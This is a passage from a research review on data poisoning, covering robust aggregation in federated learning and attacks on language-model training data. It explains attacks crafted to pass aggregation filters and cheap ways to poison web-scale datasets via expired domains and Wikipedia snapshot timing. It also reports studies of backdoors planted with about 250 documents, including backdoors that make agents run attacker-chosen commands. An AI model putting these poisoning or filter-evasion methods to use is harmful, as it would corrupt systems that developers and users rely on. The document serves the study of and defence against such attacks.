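The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Spambase and CIFAR-10, with the training data split equally and at random among 10 or 100 participants. In the attacked runs, 30% of participants sent the current model plus large random noise, trained with every label set to zero, or trained on noisy inputs. The table gives test errors on MNIST for the first two attacks.

| Rule | 10 participants, no attack | 10, random updates | 10, label flipping | 100 participants, no attack | 100, label flipping |
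|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2.80% | 2.99% | 2.96% | 3.82% | 3.98% |
| Plain averaging | 2.56% | 90.03% | 8.48% | 3.86% | 90.20% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.82% | 3.17% | 11.55% | 4.08% | 7.32% |
| Multi-Krum | 3.96% | 4.01% | 78.98% | 4.68% | 4.62% |

With ten participants and flipped labels, Multi-Krum did far worse than no defence, and the median did somewhat worse. One possible cause of Multi-Krum's poor result is that it averaged too few updates. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) describes a version that, with $n$ participants of whom $m$ are bad, can average $c$ updates only if $n - c > 2m + 2$. With three bad participants out of ten, $c$ can only be 1, so if the chosen update is bad, no other updates dilute it. With 30 out of 100, $c$ can be as high as 37. The 2026 regression experiments showed that filters, too, can do more harm than good.

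The order changed completely with 100 participants. Multi-Krum had an error of 4.62%, while plain averaging failed with an error of 90.20%. A model that reads every digit as 0 would have exactly that error, since 980 of the 10,000 test digits are zeros. A defence that looks safe with one number of participants may therefore fail with another. AFA was more consistent: over 32 combinations of dataset, scenario and number of participants, it did significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and worse in one, and better than the median in 20 and worse in two.

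AFA was also much faster than the other defences, because it compares each participant with a single average, whereas Krum compares every pair of participants. With 100 honest participants on MNIST, the server took 0.35 seconds per round with AFA, 4.51 with Multi-Krum, 3.68 with the median and 0.03 with plain averaging.

On three of the datasets, AFA blocked every bad participant, usually within ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, it blocked only 20% of noisy participants in the runs with ten participants and 2.7% in the runs with 100. Those noisy participants did little harm, since the error in the ten-participant runs was 31.61% with them and 31.94% without them. The score is therefore a weak indicator of the quality of a participant's data unless poor data also produces unusual updates.

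These tests favoured the method. Splitting the data equally and at random makes honest updates resemble one another, so bad ones stand out, and the bad participants did not try to evade the filter. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks could succeed, including backdoors, which plant behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### Attacks designed to pass the filter

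*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* soon presented such attacks, which substantially raised error rates under four robust aggregation rules. The attackers use model poisoning, altering the updates directly. This gives them more freedom than data poisoning because they can send updates that no training data would produce.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then attacked AFA itself, along with six other rules. Their attacker takes the average of the honest updates and adds a harmful direction multiplied by a factor $\gamma$:

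$$\nabla_m = \nabla_b + \gamma\, \nabla_p$$

Here $\nabla_b$ is the honest average and $\nabla_p$ is the harmful direction, for example the opposite of $\nabla_b$. Against AFA, the attacker searches for the largest $\gamma$ at which the server still accepts the malicious updates. A participant whose updates look ordinary enough to be accepted each time also keeps a good reliability score.

When 20% of participants were malicious and knew both the rule and the honest updates, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points on MNIST and 3.4 on Purchase, a dataset of shoppers' records, and AFA was the most robust of the seven rules on both. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 47.0 points with one network and 42.3 with another, VGG-11, the type the 2019 paper used. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each participant holds one person's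 handwriting, accuracy fell by 77.0 points from 84.6%.

Some of this damage depends on what the attackers know. When they knew neither the rule nor the honest updates, AFA's largest losses on CIFAR-10 were 22.2 and 19.9 points. Its loss on FEMNIST was still 74.0 points, so keeping this information secret gave almost no protection there. The 2019 results hold for the crude attacks tested, but they do not show that AFA protects a harder task against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

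*PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that earlier attacks had limited effect because malicious participants coordinated within each training round but not between rounds. Its attack keeps malicious updates consistent throughout training.

### How many participants an attacker could control

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), written with two researchers at Google, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr question the assumptions behind this line of research, including those behind their own attacks. They argue that attackers in real systems control far fewer participants than the 20 to 50% common in experiments. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device and keeping access to it.

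For data poisoning they used label flipping, because they considered the 2017 back-gradient attack too slow and ineffective. At the attack levels they call realistic, even plain averaging often withstood the attacks. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. On Purchase, model poisoning did more harm, lowering accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. For FEMNIST, the paper reports an accuracy drop of ten points in its introduction and about two in its results. Norm-bounding, a simple defence that shrinks any update longer than a set limit before averaging, kept the drop to 1% or less at those levels. It takes hardly more computation than plain averaging.

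Plain averaging withstands attacks mainly because the server picks only a few participants in each round. If it picks 50 and one participant in 10,000 is malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But large systems may pick as many as 5,000, in which case about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. The authors also score each run by the highest accuracy the model reaches, so the score misses any later damage. Their case is therefore stronger for averaging with norm-bounding than for averaging alone.

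Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, and they apply to systems with thousands or billions of devices. AFA's tests resemble the other main type of federated learning, in which a few organisations all take part in every round. If one hospital out of ten is compromised, that is 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a lasting break-in is unlikely because hospitals and banks have contracts and professionally maintained software. Even if attacks are rare, that doesn't show that the model would withstand one. It also doesn't rule out honest mistakes, such as a faulty data pipeline, which AFA was also meant to catch.

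*Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2020) tested AFA on medical records, in models that predict diabetes and heart failure. The study combined robust aggregation with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution, and k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least $k-1$ others. AFA consistently did better than the other aggregation rules when some participants were faulty or malicious. With enough data, k-anonymity at $k=4$ could help robust aggregation. The study left open how the results depend on the amount of data and the number of bad participants.

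### When participants' data differ

Hospitals treat different patients, and people type different things, so honest updates can differ widely. Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem with a second method, *FedRAD*. It uses medians to detect adversaries and weight the participants' models, then applies knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the combined predictions of several others. In their experiments, FedRAD did better than every other rule they tested, both with adversaries present and with uneven data.

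Data that is unevenly split among participants remains the main difficulty in recent work. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr split MNIST and Purchase less evenly, every attack they tried became stronger. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* and also concluded that uneven data makes poisoning worse and weakens robust aggregation.

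Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, explain why no rule can solve the problem completely. If honest data may differ without limit, a malicious update can look exactly like an honest one computed on unusual data. Any guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on the disagreement. Theirs is that the honest participants' gradients differ from the overall gradient $\nabla f$ by at most $B\lVert\nabla f\rVert + \zeta$ on average. Their bound on the remaining gradient then contains the term

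$$\frac{4c\delta\zeta}{1 - 4c\delta B}$$

where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the share of bad participants and $c$ reflects the quality of the aggregation rule. Longer training or smaller steps cannot remove this term while both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are above zero. The exact size may be pessimistic, but earlier theory shows that some error of this kind is unavoidable in general.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, eight of them malicious. Accuracy was 90.1% when the participants had similar mixes of classes, 86.9% when the mixes differed more and 69.1% when they differed greatly. In another test, the attacker tried four forged updates on the robust rule before choosing one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging, which is no better than guessing, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the robust rule. Under milder attacks,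 averaging did at least as well as the robust rule.

An uneven split of data also makes a defence more likely to reject honest participants. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust rules, includes methods that make the updates more alike before a rule is applied, for instance by averaging each one with its nearest neighbours. It also scores each rule by its worst result over a range of attacks, because a rule that resists one attack may fail against others. By that standard, AFA's losses to the 2021 attack matter more than its success against three crude attacks.

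Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, point out that even when the server correctly rejects malicious participants, the remaining ones may have too few examples of some classes, and that weighting them equally does not correct this. Their method learns the weights together with the model. It caps each weight and limits how many participants can have a nonzero weight. AFA already used unequal weights, but it based them on the amount of data and past reliability, and the server cannot tell from these which classes are missing.

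Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, give the server a small vetted dataset. The server uses it to compute a trusted direction, then adjusts each participant's update towards that direction. AFA also compares directions, but its reference is an average that includes the attackers' updates, so it needs an honest majority. A trusted reference relaxes that requirement, but the server needs vetted examples that represent data it cannot see, and these are hardest to find when the participants differ most.

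## Data supply chains for large language models, 2023 to 2026

Vetted data is scarce outside federated learning too. Muñoz-González discussed this in *How to Poison Data based on AI* (2019), a short guide for the International Data Spaces Association, which promotes standards for sharing data between organisations. He wrote that many applications learn from crowdsourced labels or from unvetted people and sensors, and that curating the data is not always possible.

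Muñoz-González advised organisations to check a small fraction of their data by hand and to reject data that makes the system worse, although testing for that can take considerable resources. He also advised them to assess how trustworthy each source is as they collect its data, and to attack their own systems systematically to find weaknesses. He recommended larger datasets, outlier detection and correcting suspicious labels, but warned that in most cases filters cannot detect coordinated or stealthy attacks, a weakness of his own 2018 defences.

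### Devices with the same flaws

Much of the research on data poisoning assumes that each poisoning point takes significant effort to add, so the attacker wants to use as few as possible. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues dispute this for data from sensors and industrial equipment. Only a few suppliers make such equipment, so many devices have the same vulnerabilities, and an attacker who can break into one can break into the rest with almost no extra effort. It then makes sense to poison many points slightly instead of a few conspicuously. They use this argument to justify testing poisoning fractions that other researchers might consider unrealistic.

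They do not support the argument with cost figures or a real incident. The argument also conflicts with the estimate by Shejwalkar and colleagues that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of the phones in a large federated system. The disagreement is about whether an attack costs more when there are more devices, and the answer probably differs between a factory that uses one model of sensor and a system of a billion phones.

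Muñoz-González's experiments used small classifiers and regression models. His 2019 guide mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down 16 hours after its 2016 launch because it had begun to post offensive messages in response to hostile users. But he does not appear to have published any research on large language models, so the evidence connecting his findings to those models' training data comes from other people.

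### The cost of altering web-scale datasets

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could alter large public datasets cheaply. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, describes a weakness the team found in datasets that are lists of web addresses. Developers download the content later, and anyone who has bought an expired domain on the list controls what they receive from it. Buying enough domains for an effective attack would often have cost about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M.

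The other weakness is that Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at predictable times. Someone who edits a page shortly before it is copied can get false text into the copy before other editors correct the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents, and poisoning seemed to become impractical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.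 They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. By comparison, altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, which is nearly 1,700 times the fraction that was enough for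 the largest model.

Other experiments showed the same pattern. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor switched the output from English to German. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

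The pretraining result covers only simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that it may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main obstacle has always been getting any chosen document into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

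### Backdoors that survive later training

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argued that secure data collection, rigorous cleaning and multiple training stages make language models hard to poison in practice. More recent evidence weakens the argument about training stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker.

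The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of poison. An ordinary trigger is text that might appear in users' own requests, while an attacker has to plant a rare trigger in something the agent reads.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
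| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

Much smaller amounts of poison had much less effect. Hu and colleagues tested these only with the rare trigger on the largest model, in single runs. Success fell from 20.0% at a poisoning fraction of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, then rose slightly to 1.4% at 0.0005%. The rise is probably noise, since 1.4% of about 1,000 test prompts is about 14 prompts. The 1.4% should be compared with the 20.0%, because the 92.7% in the table is for a different trigger.

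The smallest dose in the 2026 experiments was 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues. But these documents were shorter and totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 2025 study. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore produced a reliable backdoor in the 2025 study but a barely measurable one in the 2026 experiments, where the behaviour was more complex and the model had gone through post-training, so 250 documents is not a general threshold. The 2026 experiments also cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their fraction of the training data matters more, because every model trained on the same amount of data.

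Both studies placed the poison directly in the training data, so they did not test He and colleagues' other objections, which concern data collection and cleaning. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Victoria Graf and colleagues found that poisoned content can pass through realistic systems for collecting web text.

### Poison without a trigger

False information in training data can do harm without a trigger. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training dataset, by adding medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

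The effect was modest, and the 0.001% figure understates how concentrated the poisoning was. Most of the Pile has nothing to do with medicine, so the false articles must have made up a much larger share of the text on their topics. The overall poisoning rate was misleading in the same way when Muñoz-González's pGAN attack targeted a single digit.

The medical researchers' defence checks the model's answers, rather than its training data, against a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that the defence caught 91.9% of malicious content. The review gives an overall F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Together, these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false.

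In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could remove poisoned data before training, under better conditions than any real defender would have. Their attack used fine-tuning data to make models more favourable to a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The model checked every example three times, and they discarded any example it flagged even once. In a separate test, the model reworded every answer. The attack survived both defences and worked on models from different developers, including GPT-4.1, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2.

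Draganov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the data carry the effect. Some of their attempts also failed. They planted a backdoor that made models more favourable to Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but could not produce the reverse. The attacker needed a large share of the fine-tuning data. With that share held at 40%, 2,000 poisoned examples worked as well as 4,000. The results are strong evidence against relying on filters to protect small fine-tuning datasets that an attacker can heavily influence, but they offer little evidence about attacks that poison a tiny fraction of pretraining data.

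### Fractions and counts

In the 2017 experiments, poisoning about 4% of the training data was enough for a damaging attack on one digit. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, 4% would be 10.4 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. That is some 25,000 times the 250 documents their backdoor required.

The attackers in these studies had different goals, so the figures do not show that language models are 25,000 times easier to poison. An indiscriminate attack has to outweigh the many correct examples in the clean data, so more clean data requires more poison, as in the condition Lu, Kamath and Yu derived. A backdoor's trigger may never appear in the clean data, in which case even a large amount of clean data does little to counteract the backdoor.

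A reader of Draganov and colleagues' post suggested the same reason for the difference between their result and the 250-document study. The explanation is plausible but untested, and clean data do have some effect on backdoors, since further clean training gradually weakened them. If the explanation is correct, Muñoz-González's fractions are a poor guide to backdoors in pretraining but a better guide to attacks that change a model's behaviour in general, particularly during fine-tuning, where a dataset may have only a few thousand examples.

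Much of his work also relies on linear models, which indiscriminate attacks harm more than they harm neural networks. For backdoors the opposite may be true. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron that can learn a new feature from its data, and compare it with a linear model. They ask how strong a trigger, $\alpha$, the attacker needs for a given success rate when a small fraction $\pi$ of one class is poisoned:

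$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature-learning}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

With a hundredth as much poisoned data, the trigger must be ten times stronger against the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger against the other model. In experiments on images, networks that learned features could also be backdoored with weaker triggers than networks with fixed features at every poisoning fraction. A security estimate based on a linear model could therefore understate the risk of backdoors. However, the theory does not fully explain why a constant number of poisoned samples can be enough, because it still requires a stronger trigger as the poisoned fraction falls, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout.

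### What official guidance asks for

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, advise organisations to use reliable sources and record where their data came from. The records should be cryptographically signed and kept in a ledger that allows additions but no later changes. Organisations should also sign each revision of a dataset and use hashes, short codes calculated from the data, to detect tampering.

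Hashes would stop the attack through expired domains, because the new content would not match the hash the dataset's curator recorded, but they cannot show that the original data were sound. In the cases that concern Muñoz-González, the poison often comes through a legitimate channel, such as a compromised sensor or a PDFRate user who gives false feedback, so its signature would be valid and its recorded origin correct. Provenance records would still let the operator trace bad data and remove everything from the same source. They would also support the trust measurements he recommended in 2019, much as AFA keeps reliability scores for participants.

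The guidance acknowledges that text crawled from the open web usually has no trusted original to compare with. It suggests accepting material only when many websites agree, for instance on the caption of an image. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' argument about similar devices suggests that such agreement is weak evidence if one flaw gives an attacker control of many sources. The guidance advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists.

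Muñoz-González's later attacks evaded anomaly filters, which casts more doubt on the guidance's advice to remove anomalies before training. The guidance also treats gradual changes in performance as a likely sign of natural drift and abrupt ones as a likely sign of an attack. But an attacker could make the changes gradual, and a backdoor need not affect ordinary performance.

Both the guidance and his 2019 advice recommend adding clean data. This helped against pGAN but not against the backdoors in the 250-document study. The guidance also recommends federated learning to protect privacy, although this method prevents the operator from inspecting the training examples.

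Muñoz-González advises testing systems with systematic attacks, and the guidance similarly calls for adversarial testing before deployment. Backdoors are hard to test for because the tester does not know the trigger. *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English and French language models, includes deliberately planted triggers so that researchers can practise finding them. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do and checking its commands before they run, safeguards that do not depend on finding the trigger.
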